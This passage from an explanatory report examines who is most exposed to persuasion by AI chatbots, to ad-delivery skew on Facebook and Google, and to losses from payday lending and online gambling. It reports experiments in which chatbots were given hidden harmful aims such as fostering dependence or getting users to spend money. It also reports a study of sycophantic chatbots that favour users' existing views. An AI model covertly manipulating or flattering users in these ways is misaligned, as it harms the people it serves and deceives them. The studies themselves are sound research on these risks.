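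The researchers then looked for traits that predicted harmful switches. In financial situations, lower self-esteem did (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong about 3% of the time). Unemployment (p = 0.08) and greater trust in AI (p = 0.09) were also linked to harmful switches, but missed the usual threshold of 0.05. In emotional situations, people who valued social obligations more made better choices, and more emotionally attached people possibly made worse ones (p = 0.08).

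There are two reasons not to rely on the self-esteem result. The researchers tested many traits in two kinds of situation, so one or two results would probably be statistically significant by chance. Their statistical model also pools people who talked to a manipulative chatbot with people who talked to a neutral one. It shows that people with low self-esteem made more harmful switches on average, which could happen if they changed their minds more after any conversation. To show that manipulation works better on them, the researchers would have to test whether the manipulative chatbot increased harmful switches, relative to the neutral one, more among people with low self-esteem than among people with high self-esteem.

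In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the UK and the US talked with GPT-4o about an everyday problem, such as money, work or relationships. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to spend money. Those conversations shifted beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while conversations with hidden aims that served the user shifted them by roughly zero. The researchers suggest that people already agreed with much of the good advice, so their beliefs had less room to shift towards it.

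Shen and colleagues recorded income, education and relationship status, but they don't report in the main text whether any group moved further than another. The spread of individual changes gives a rough clue. The standard deviation was about 22 points whether or not the model had a hidden aim. If the model with a hidden aim had swayed some people enormously and others not at all, the spread should have been larger. But this check would miss a small group of more easily persuaded people. If a tenth of people had moved 30 points more than the rest, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 24.

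### Does it help to know the person?

Worries about vulnerable people often centre on personalisation, because a system that knows someone's weaknesses could target them. The evidence on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed, and the largest experiments found that it added little.

In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring messages. They put the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on data that included nine political and demographic details, and had a second model use all of this to pick the most persuasive reply. Together these methods added an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Instructing the model to supply facts added 2.3 points. Shen and colleagues gave their model a profile of the user's values and personality. When the model had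 harmful aims, it shifted beliefs by 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes another political experiment in which any gain from tailoring was extremely small.

In an earlier study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, however, messages that AI had matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that different definitions of personalisation may explain some of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that people reveal a good deal about themselves to a chatbot over several turns, but nothing to a written advertisement. A "generic" chatbot would then already be personalised to some extent, so adding a profile would help less.

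None of this settles whether some groups are easier to persuade. Suppose lonely people moved 16 points after a conversation and everyone else moved 8, whatever arguments the model used. Lonely people would be twice as susceptible, but knowing who was lonely would not make the model more persuasive in a given conversation. That knowledge would still help a seller decide whom to contact. Personalisation experiments test which message to use on a given person, but ad delivery also involves choosing who sees the message.

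The profiles also contained fairly general information, such as age, party and personality, rather than immediate difficulties, such as a payment missed yesterday. Jiang and colleagues' customer-service chatbots, described earlier, did use disclosures of that kind, but the study measured what the chatbots said, not whether it influenced people.

### Age, education, trust and frequency of use

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is one of a few smaller studies that compare people by individual trait. It had 274 US adults each talk to one of three chatbots, which collected for charity, solicited money by any means for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. Education, trust in AI and experience with AI did not significantly predict who complied, but the estimate for education is imprecise. Each step up the education scale could have lowered the odds of complying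 by 17% or raised them by 25%, and four steps could have roughly halved the odds or more than doubled them. Counting charitable gifts as persuasion also makes the result harder to interpret, since giving to charity is little evidence of vulnerability. A short tutorial on how language models work cut the odds of complying by 42%, which suggests that susceptibility depends partly on what people have recently learned, not only on fixed traits.

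The evidence on frequent users is better, and it goes against the common fear that they are more vulnerable. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied chatbots' tendency to flatter users and back what they already think. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to share, and let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and more so among those who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02). Frequent users may have learned to discount the flattery and use the information. If so, newcomers are the greater concern. But people choose how often to use AI, so the frequent users may have differed in other ways, and weekly use is much lighter than the heavy use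 of companion apps.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that older and younger people were about equally likely to prefer an AI-written advertisement to a human-written one, although their ability to recognise the AI-written one differed strongly by age. Like the 45-of-49 result, this finding compares AI with humans and doesn't show how much either advertisement persuaded each age group.

| Trait | Reported results |
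|---|---|
| Age | No significant effect on preferring AI-written advertisements (*LLM-Generated Ads*); no breakdown in the main results of Akbulut and colleagues or Shen and colleagues |
| Education | No significant effect, with a wide margin of error (Fan and colleagues) |
| Income | No breakdown in the main results of Akbulut, Sabour or Shen and their colleagues; unemployment fell short of significance (Sabour and colleagues) |
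| Loneliness | Not measured directly; Sabour and colleagues recorded social support but do not list it among the traits that mattered |
| Trust in AI | Fell short of significance (Sabour and colleagues); no significant effect (Fan and colleagues) |
| Frequency of use | Weekly users moved further from their initial leaning (Conlon and Schwardmann); no significant effect of AI experience (Fan and colleagues) |

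The clearest exception comes from research on websites, not chatbots. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested interface designs that push people into choices they may not want, for instance by making it awkward to decline. Mild versions more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and less educated people were significantly more susceptible to them. These designs work on people who don't notice the trick or don't keep refusing, which may be why their effect varies with education while that of a long policy argument does not. A chatbot selling something could use both these tricks and long arguments.

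Fraud against older people is another plausible exception. The closest study here is Fan and colleagues' test of a chatbot that asked people for money, but their model of who complied does not include age.

### Who is missing from the experiments

Sabour and colleagues accepted only people without a current physical or mental illness, because taking part might have distressed people who were ill. Shen and colleagues avoided self-harm and other serious topics, and say their results may therefore understate the danger when more is at stake. These precautions are reasonable, since no ethics committee should approve a test of how easily a chatbot can talk a depressed person into something harmful. But they leave the same kind of gap that Rogers and colleagues described in medical research.

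Recruitment narrows the sample further. Most of these studies found participants through online panels, whose members answer surveys for money. Shen and colleagues' participants had a mean age of 42, and 72% of them used AI frequently or daily. Sabour and colleagues required participants to have a computer and previous experience with AI assistants. An 88-year-old who lives alone and rarely goes online is unlikely to appear in either sample. Several of the studies admitted only adults, so their results don't cover children or most teenagers. Many also dropped people who failed a check on attention or engagement, which improves the data but may exclude people who are exhausted, confused or in pain.

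When studies leave out people who are severely ill or isolated, they compare people who are fairly well with people who are slightly less well. Such a comparison can show little difference in how easily people are persuaded, even if severe illness or isolation has a large effect. But the missing groups aren't necessarily easier to persuade. A depressed person might accept whatever the chatbot suggests, or might lose interest after two messages.

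The experiments also compare people by lasting traits, whereas the situational accounts described earlier attribute vulnerability to circumstances. None of these studies tested the same person both in ordinary circumstances and soon after an event such as a bereavement. Nearly all of them tested single sessions or a handful of conversations. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, argues that influence depends on the individual user and can build up with repeated exposure. In her team's month-long trial with 3,500 people, participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which a ten-minute experiment could not have detected.

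### Unequal harm without unequal susceptibility

On this evidence, healthy adults on survey panels probably don't differ enormously in how much a chatbot can persuade them, but nobody seems to know whether the same is true of people who are seriously ill, isolated or very young. A particular product could still persuade some people four times as much as others, but these experiments give no general reason to assume so.

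In the first section's lender example, people in debt bore 92% of the losses, partly because each message was twice as effective on them. If each message were only as effective on them as on everyone else, the 600 they received would produce 15 extra sign-ups, and the 400 sent to others would produce 10. At £200 per sign-up for people in debt and £50 for others, the losses would be £3,000 and £500. The total loss would fall by almost half, but people in debt would still bear 86% of it, and their burden ratio would fall only from 4.6 to 4.3, because they would still receive more messages and lose more per sign-up.

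People may also differ more in how often they encounter AI persuasion than in how susceptible they are to it. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that across digital content, the number of exposures tends to vary far more than how persuasive each exposure is. When they contacted people in the same study again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If repeated conversations renew the effect, which they did not test, someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot every day could end up much more influenced than an equally susceptible person who talks to it once.

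Even if vulnerable people were no easier to persuade than others, they might still be exposed to more persuasion. A system that maximises conversions, like the one in the last section, also favours people who would have signed up anyway, and people in debt may already be looking for a loan.

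## Does online advertising reach vulnerable people more often?

On a real platform, the advertiser and the platform decide who sees a message. In the last section's experiments, the researchers decided who talked to the chatbot, so we can learn little about exposure from them. Audits of Facebook have found that older people see more scam and clickbait advertisements than younger people, and that the platform's own choices seem to cause part of the gap. Disadvantaged groups also see some useful offers less often. Researchers know much less about people who are poor, ill or lonely, because most of the audits measured gender, race or age, which are easier to observe.

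### How an advertisement reaches a person

The advertiser writes the advertisement, chooses an audience and sets an objective and a budget. The audience can be a list of customers that the advertiser uploads, a "lookalike" audience that Facebook builds from users who resemble the people on such a list, or everyone. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) found in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* that about a fifth of the advertisements shown to a panel of Facebook users were open to all 267 million adult users in the US. The broader the audience, the more control the platform has over who in it sees the advertisement.

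A campaign's objective determines which response the platform tries to get, and may also change who sees the advertisement. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency's Google search advertisements for a website that helps people start businesses. Two campaigns had the same settings, except that one aimed for clicks and the other for conversions, which here meant a second click on a useful link. Among users whom Google labelled male or female, men accounted for 55% of views in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign. The agency wanted an even split. Men clicked more often and women were marginally more likely to convert, which may explain the difference, but the researchers could not check this without access to Google's system.

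When a space opens in a user's feed, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's scoring rule:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total wins, so an ad can beat higher bids if the platform expects the user to respond to it. Meta usually sets the bid for each user, within the advertiser's budget, and doesn't report those bids to the advertiser.

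Suppose the lender from the first section competes with a car dealer for one advertising space in each of two people's feeds. The lender bids £10 per sign-up, the dealer bids £30 per test drive, and each advertisement has a quality score worth 2p. The figures are invented.

| | Person who missed a bill | Person who didn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of signing up for a loan | 4% | 1% |
| Lender's total value | 42p | 12p |
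| Chance of booking a test drive | 0.4% | 2% |
| Dealer's total value | 14p | 62p |

The lender wins the first person and the dealer wins the second, although neither advertiser targeted anyone in particular. To win the second person as well, the lender would have to bid more than £60 per sign-up. The first person is cheap to reach because the dealer bids little for her. If the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, the lender reaches her for about 14p. The price stays low only while few advertisers want to reach her, and a second lender with the same offer would raise it to about 42p.

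In their 2019 audit, Ali and colleagues ran one advertisement to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the smallest budgets and less than 45% at large ones. The likely reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with little money loses most of the auctions for them. By the same logic, a seller on a small budget would mostly reach people other advertisers bid less for, who might include people with little money to spend. The experiment compared only men and women, though, so it doesn't show whether poor people are cheaper to reach.

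Platforms also limit repetition. Ali and colleagues explain that platforms sometimes pass over an advertiser that has just won an auction for the same user, and may spread a budget over the whole campaign. In the 2023 panel, participants saw each advertisement a median of two times, and only about 5% of advertisements appeared more than three times to one participant. These limits make it harder for a single seller to spend a large budget on the same few people, as the seller in the earlier worked example did, but twenty different lenders could still each show the same person two advertisements.

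### How auditors isolate the platform's part

Suppose a college's advertisement reaches an audience that is 60% Black. The platform may have predicted that Black users would respond more. But perhaps fewer white users were online that day, or other advertisers outbid the college for them. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using only one advertisement.

Researchers can isolate the platform's role in choosing who sees an advertisement by running two or more at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective. Who is online and what rivals are bidding then affect all of them alike, so any difference in delivery must come from how the platform treats their content. When Ali and colleagues did this in 2019, advertisements about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 80% male, and ones about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female.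 The audience for content about hip-hop was over 85% Black, and the audience for content about country music was over 80% white. The picture had a particularly strong effect. An advertisement with a headline and text aimed at men but a picture aimed at women went mostly to women.

Bodybuilding and cosmetics interest different people, so some of this sorting is harmless. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, looked for two offers that would seem much the same to a user but have different histories. They chose online degrees at for-profit and public colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public ones. Research that they cite has found that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often, and earn less, than comparable students elsewhere. Their experiment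 worked as follows:

1. They paired each for-profit college with a public one. All the colleges offered part-time online degrees, had at least 5,000 students, admitted about half of applicants or more, and already advertised on Meta's platforms.
2. They built an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from public records in North Carolina. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore took all the Black voters from one group of regions and all the white voters from another, so that each viewer's region revealed their race.
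3. They ran the two advertisements together for 24 hours with $50 each, optimised for clicks. Both had the same headline apart from the college's name, and a picture of the campus or logo with no faces.
4. They repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case people in one region simply used Facebook differently.

The measure of skew was

D = Black share of the for-profit college's viewers − Black share of the public college's viewers

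If both advertisements reached audiences that were 60% Black, D would be 0, because something other than the choice of college would explain the 60%.

In all six experiments, the for-profit college's advertisement reached an audience with a larger Black share than the public college's did, and the difference, D, was statistically significant in five. In one comparison of Strayer University with Colorado State University, D was 0.07, or 7 percentage points. It rose to 0.11 when the researchers switched to the kind of advertisement the colleges really use, showing a Black student for Strayer and a white student for Colorado State. The researchers also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The advertisement for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the paired public college.

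This is good evidence that Meta's system directed advertisements for the two kinds of college to different people, but not that its predictions were wrong. Black users may have been more likely to click on Strayer's advertisement, perhaps because they knew the name or someone who had studied there. The researchers could not eliminate such differences, but they tried to limit them by avoiding elite colleges and choosing an audience with no special tie to the colleges' locations.

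The skew is also modest. Half the intended audience was Black, so DeVry's 52% and the public college's 44% give exposure ratios of 1.04 and 0.88. The seller in the earlier worked example reached a ratio of 10. But these advertisements ran for one day on $50, without data on who enrolled. A campaign that runs for months and reports each sale back to the platform gives it far more opportunity to concentrate delivery, so a one-day audit may understate the skew in ordinary advertising.

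### Who sees scams and clickbait?

Researchers can't ethically run scam advertisements to see who receives them, so Ali and colleagues (2023) studied the advertisements Facebook was already showing people. A browser extension recorded every advertisement in each participant's desktop feed for three months, along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had chosen its audience. The 132 participants who contributed enough data saw more than 83,000 different advertisements between November 2021 and September 2022. The researchers and two trained assistants sorted about 32,600 of these by hand, visiting the seller's website and reading its reviews to decide whether an advertisement was deceptive.

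Participants also said which advertisements they disliked. They disliked 44–50% of those in four categories, compared with 29% of those for everyday products, and the researchers called the four categories "problematic":

- Deceptive advertisements included scams, false claims and predatory offers.
- Clickbait withheld information or used sensational claims to get a click.
- Potentially prohibited advertisements appeared to break Facebook's rules, for example by selling tobacco or unsafe supplements.
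- Sensitive advertisements covered subjects that Facebook restricts, such as loans, gambling and weight loss.

The researchers then compared groups by the share of each person's advertisements that fell into these categories, to account for differences in how much people used Facebook. To isolate the platform's role, they repeated the comparison using only advertisements that advertisers had left open to every adult in the US. The table shows the extra share in percentage points. "Older" means born before 1980, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

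| Group and type of advertisement | All advertisements | Open to every US adult |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older people, all problematic | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Older people, clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Older people, deceptive | +1.1 | +1.1 (n.s.) |
| Black people, clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (n.s.) |
| Hispanic people, deceptive | +0.5 (n.s.) | +2.8 |

(For older people and clickbait, the paper also gives a figure of 1.3 in the first column.)

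Deceptive advertisements are rare, so even these small gaps can be large in relative terms. Such advertisements made up about 0.8% of those shown to the comparison group of younger white men without degrees. An extra 1.1 percentage points would more than double that rate for an older person, although the 0.8% figure is imprecise. Among advertisements open to everyone, the rate for Hispanic participants was about three times the comparison group's 1.4%, but that result is based on only 16 people.

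The gap for older people persisted even when advertisers did not choose whom to target, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system contributed to it. Advertisers also contributed, since those placing deceptive, clickbait and financial advertisements included older age groups more often than sellers of everyday products did.

Black participants saw more clickbait, and the platform may well have contributed to this gap along with advertisers' targeting. The researchers conclude that targeting was the only cause, but the figures don't really support this. The estimate barely changes between the two columns, from 1.3 to 1.1, and probably loses statistical significance because the second comparison uses far fewer advertisements.

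The study provides little evidence about poverty. Its closest measure was education, and participants without a degree did not see significantly more problematic advertisements than graduates. It didn't compare people by income, illness or loneliness, and it covered only desktop computers. However, 36 of the 132 participants accounted for 80% of the views of deceptive advertisements, whereas 60 accounted for the same share of views of advertisements for everyday products. Age and ethnicity explain only part of that concentration, so some other trait or habit must make some people much more likely to see deceptive advertisements.

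### What Meta's documents add

One such habit is clicking on scam advertisements, according to the internal Meta documents mentioned earlier, which Horwitz reported on for Reuters in November 2025. The documents also show that in late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

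Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to provide it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* (2025), no platform publishes how common scams are in its advertising, so outsiders can't easily check Meta's figures or compare the company with its rivals.

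How the scam advertisements are distributed matters more here than whether the 15 billion estimate is several times too high. Meta has billions of users, so an even spread would give each person only a handful a day. If delivery depends on past clicks, a minority will see many more, which fits what the 2023 panel found. But Horwitz reports no breakdown by age, income or health, and clicking is only a rough proxy for vulnerability. Meta may show more scams both to a sceptic who clicked out of curiosity and lost no money and to someone who has already lost their savings and can hardly afford another loss.

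The documents also show how much exposure depends on enforcement. Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China in 2024 came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. In another document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, while the advertisements with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. A fine of that size is an example of the charges described earlier that are too small to change who receives the messages.

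Several lawsuits make the stronger claim that Meta knowingly helped scammers find vulnerable people. In one class action, three American users say that the company helped create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over scam advertisements. It alleges that Meta used data about its users to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond, and that groups such as senior citizens lost substantial sums (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta is contesting such lawsuits, and argued in one case that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user away from misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

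These are allegations, and the published documents support a narrower claim, that Meta staff knew about the pattern. A system that shows more scams to people who click on them would produce much the same pattern whether or not anyone at Meta intended it.

### Useful offers that miss people

Platforms don't necessarily send disadvantaged people more of every kind of advertisement, and a benefits office may have trouble reaching them. Corpus and Koenecke cite research on a California campaign for a public nutrition programme that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. They also describe an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in which advertisements for careers in science and technology were meant for men and women equally but went to more men, because women cost more to reach.

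Campaigns may miss women and poor people for different reasons. Many advertisers want to reach women, so high prices can explain why a campaign misses them. Poor people should be cheap to reach if few advertisers want them, so a more likely reason for missing them is that the platform predicts they won't respond. A person who has never claimed a benefit online leaves no record to suggest that she would claim one now. Some people are also hard for the platform to classify. Corpus and Koenecke note that users whose gender Google can't infer tend to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low socio-economic status. An advertiser who targets men and women separately to treat them equally leaves these users out.

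In the college experiments, Black users in the test audience were more likely than white users to see DeVry's advertisement and less likely to see the public college's. If the public college is the better choice, both differences disadvantage Black users, but a count of harmful advertisements would include only the first.

Evidence that vulnerable people see fewer offers of good credit is weaker. In the 2023 panel, the share of advertisements that were financial was 4.5 percentage points lower for women than for other participants. But this category included savings accounts as well as high-interest loans, so the women may have missed useful offers, avoided bad ones, or both. The study also did not test whether people on low incomes saw fewer of the better offers.

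Regulators have done more to help ads for opportunities reach all groups than to stop scam ads from concentrating on some people. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it. If one gender or racial group sees the ad too rarely, the system adjusts the bids to correct this. The settlement covers only housing ads, but Meta chose to apply the system to job and credit ads too.

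Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by running the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing and once without a label. With the system off, more than 10% of views would have had to move between racial groups to match the eligible audience in all 18 comparisons. With it on, the figure was below 10% every time. The voluntary extension to job and credit advertisements had much less effect. The audience for a hair product advertisement was 60–65% Black with no label and about 43% Black when it was labelled as housing, which was close to the eligible share. When it was labelled as a job or credit offer, the audience was still 55–60% Black. This part of the test used a single advertisement and three audiences, but the results were consistent.

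Meta's settlement with the Justice Department requires the company to balance who sees housing advertisements by gender and estimated race, so it wouldn't correct a loan advertisement shown mainly to people in debt, or an advertisement for a fake investment scheme shown mainly to pensioners. The department said court oversight of the balancing system would last until 27 June 2026.

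## Who supplies the profits in high-cost lending and online gambling?

The Facebook audits recorded who saw an advertisement, but not what it later cost them. High-cost lenders and online gambling companies keep records of that cost. Lenders earn money from fees and interest, and gambling operators' revenue is what their customers lose, so researchers can use accounts to work out how the losses are divided. Researchers can't tell from accounts how much of the loss marketing caused, or who is vulnerable, since people who spend heavily may be able to afford it.

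### Repeat borrowing on payday loans

A payday loan is a small loan due in full, usually on the borrower's next payday. A common fee in the US is $15 per $100 borrowed, so a $300 loan costs $45 for about two weeks. A borrower who can't spare $345 when the loan is due can pay the $45 and postpone repayment, or repay and quickly borrow again. Someone who does this six times, for seven loans in a row, pays $315 in fees for the use of $300.

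The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied more than 12 million payday loans in *Data Point: Payday Lending* (2014). Borrowers renewed more than 80% of them within 14 days. Only 15% of new loans started a sequence of ten or more, but these sequences contained half of all loans. Lenders therefore make much of their money from the minority of borrowers who take out ten or more loans in a row. Among new borrowers whose income arrived monthly, 22% took at least one loan per month on average. Most borrowers with monthly income were living on government benefits, so heavy use and low income overlapped in this group.

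*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman, 2022) found that customers of a large payday lender predicted their repeat borrowing fairly accurately on average. In an experiment, borrowers put their chance of taking another loan in the next eight weeks at 70% on average, and 74% of the comparison group did so. The least experienced quarter underestimated how much they would borrow, while the other three quarters were right on average. The experiment tested an explanation critics often give for repeat borrowing, that people mistakenly expect to be able to repay in two weeks. The researchers had asked 103 experts for their predictions, and the experts expected borrowers to be far too optimistic.

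Borrowers were right on average, but some may have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The study also covered existing customers of a single lender, so it would have missed people who had sworn off payday loans after a bad experience. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the industry's income comes from customers who don't expect to take out another loan.

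The experiment also offered some borrowers a bonus for staying out of debt. They valued the bonus more than they would have for the money alone, which suggests that they wanted help to stop borrowing. In the researchers' model, a ban on payday loans left borrowers worse off, while limits on repeat borrowing could help them.

Given these results, how well the word "predatory" fits this lending depends on its definition. If it means profiting from borrowers' false hopes of getting out of debt, it fits lending to the newest customers much better than lending to the rest. Many experienced borrowers foresee the cost, but the word may still fit lending to them if it means profiting from people who are short of money and struggle to stop borrowing. A clearer warning about fees would mainly help the newest customers.

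### How lenders find and sort borrowers

People who want a loan identify themselves to online lead sellers, whereas the lender in the first section had to infer who was in debt from traces such as late-night browsing. A lead is a potential customer's details, which one company collects and sells to another. *Led Astray* (2015), by the US research group Upturn, describes how lead sellers advertise on search engines to people looking for quick loans, send them to a website with an application form, and sell the completed forms, often through automated auctions. The form can include the applicant's income, employer and bank details, so the buyer knows a great deal about their finances before making an offer.

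The buyer who pays the most for a loan applicant's details does not necessarily offer the best loan. In a 2017 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lead seller Blue Global promised to match applicants with suitable loans but sold their details to the first buyer willing to pay, regardless of loan terms. The system selects people in need without any model of vulnerability, because few people who can borrow cheaply fill in this kind of loan application. It is unclear how much extra borrowing the system causes, since many applicants were already looking for a loan.

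Credit card offers provide better evidence that lenders offer different terms to different people. In *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar studied offers that US companies had mailed to households. Less educated households received offers with lower introductory interest rates but higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Offers for cards that earned air miles went mainly to the most educated households, and these cards relied much less on such fees.

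This pattern fits Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, in which a bank charges more to customers it expects to make mistakes. The study covers offers, though, so it doesn't show how much each group paid. Education is also only a proxy for the ability to foresee a fee.

Ru and Schoar also found that card companies relied more heavily on the delayed fees after US states made unemployment insurance more generous. A likely reason is that companies can't collect a late fee from a customer who loses their income and defaults, and more generous insurance makes such defaults less likely. The risk of default had given the poorest customers some protection from this kind of pricing.

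### Do people in deprived areas lose more to online gambling?

The best account data on gambling come from Great Britain. For its *Patterns of Play* project, the British social research organisation NatCen obtained records from seven large operators for July 2018 to June 2019. In *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*, Forrest and McHale (2022) analysed a sample of 139,152 accounts, representing 10.23 million accounts. The researchers chose the sample themselves, oversampled frequent gamblers, and weighted the results to match the operators' full customer base.

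The analysis separates betting on outside events, such as football matches and horse races, from gaming, which includes slots, casino games, bingo and poker. Each account included a deprivation rank for the customer's neighbourhood, an area of about 1,500 people, based on income, employment, health and other measures. The table and the shares of accounts and losses compare the most and least deprived fifths of areas. The burden ratios assume that each fifth holds 20% of the population, which is close to the true figure for England.

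| Product and area | Share of accounts | Share of losses | Burden ratio | Loss per account (average = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaming, most deprived | 29.2% | 25.2% | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Gaming, least deprived | 12.9% | 15.0% | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| Slots, most deprived | 31.0% | 25.5% | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Slots, least deprived | 11.6% | 14.3% | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| Betting, most deprived | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.07 | 1.02 |
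| Betting, least deprived | 18.6% | 18.0% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The burden ratio can be split into two parts:

burden ratio = (share of accounts ÷ share of population) × (loss per account ÷ average loss per account)

For gaming, this gives 1.46 × 0.86 = 1.26 in the most deprived areas and 0.65 × 1.16 = 0.75 in the least deprived. The gap is due entirely to participation, because the most deprived fifth had more than twice as many gaming accounts as the least deprived fifth but lost less per account.

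The median gaming customer in the most deprived tenth of areas lost £32 over the year, compared with £20 in the least deprived tenth. The mean loss was higher in the least deprived tenth, at £385 compared with £244, because a small number of people staking large sums pulled it up. Customers in deprived areas staked less on each gamble, £1.01 on average compared with £3.38, but played more often and for longer.

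Bingo had the steepest gradient, with 39% of customers living in the most deprived fifth of areas. Forrest and McHale attribute this largely to taste. People in deprived areas also play more bingo offline, and access to bingo halls is unlikely to explain the pattern because it is even stronger online, where players don't need a hall nearby. But the accounts don't record who received advertisements, so they can't show whether marketing added to the difference.

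For betting, the burden ratios of 1.07 and 0.90 don't show the difference in what people bought. The most deprived fifth staked 18.4% of the money but had 21.3% of the losses. Bettors there lost 10.6% of what they staked, compared with 6.2% in the least deprived fifth. In football, people in deprived areas tended to choose longer odds, which often means combining several predictions into one bet. The bookmaker takes its margin on every part of such a bet. If it kept 5% on each of four parts, the bettor would lose an average of 18.5% of the stake (1 − 0.95⁴). Forrest and McHale note concerns that bookmakers promote these bets heavily, but say nobody has tested whether the promotion works better in deprived areas.

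All these figures describe places rather than people. Even in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods in England, only about 33% of households count as income-deprived, compared with 2.5% in the least deprived tenth, so the heaviest losers in a poor area could be its richest residents. But the burden ratio counts every pound equally, and losing £244 usually matters more to someone on a low income. If customers in deprived areas are poorer on average, as seems likely, a ratio of 1.26 understates how unequally the harm falls.

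A follow-up survey provides some evidence about individuals. Among people who said they had found it difficult to manage financially in 2018–19, 25% had lost more than £700 on their sampled account, compared with 12% of those who said they were living comfortably. NatCen's *Online gambling* (2022) says the survey reached 1,806 customers of two operators and doesn't represent the whole sample. The survey also can't show whether hardship led to gambling or the reverse, and people who lost heavily may well remember the period as difficult.

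Across all the accounts, the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 23.2% of losses and the least deprived fifth 16.7%. Forrest and McHale expect the industry as a whole to rely more on deprived areas than these figures suggest. The seven operators held 85.5% of the online betting market but only 37.5% of the online gaming market, and losses rise more steeply with deprivation in gaming than in betting.

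### Heavy spenders and people with gambling problems

Losses were spread far more unevenly between individuals than between areas. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, ranked the same accounts by the total amount staked. The top 1% supplied 37.4% of the operators' revenue, the top 10% supplied 79.0%, and the bottom half supplied about 0.5%. These figures cover betting and gaming together. Concentration tends to be weaker in other industries. A study they cite of 339 American companies found that the top fifth of customers provided 67% of sales on average, while the top fifth of gambling accounts provided 89.2% of revenue.

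The researchers ranked people by stakes rather than losses because some gamblers win. If one customer loses £100 and another wins £50, the operator keeps £50, so the first customer's loss equals 200% of its revenue. Ranking by stakes also counts people who bet heavily but won that year as heavy gamblers, and the operator can expect to make money from them in the long run.

The top 10% includes anyone who staked more than £4,568 in a year. Gamblers can reach that total by restaking winnings, and a typical loss at that level was in the low hundreds of pounds, so they need not be rich or desperate. The top 1% staked at least £70,000 and typically lost a few thousand pounds. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research suggesting that the risk of harm starts to rise at about the spending level of the top 10%, but that only 7–12% of people above recommended limits experience harm.

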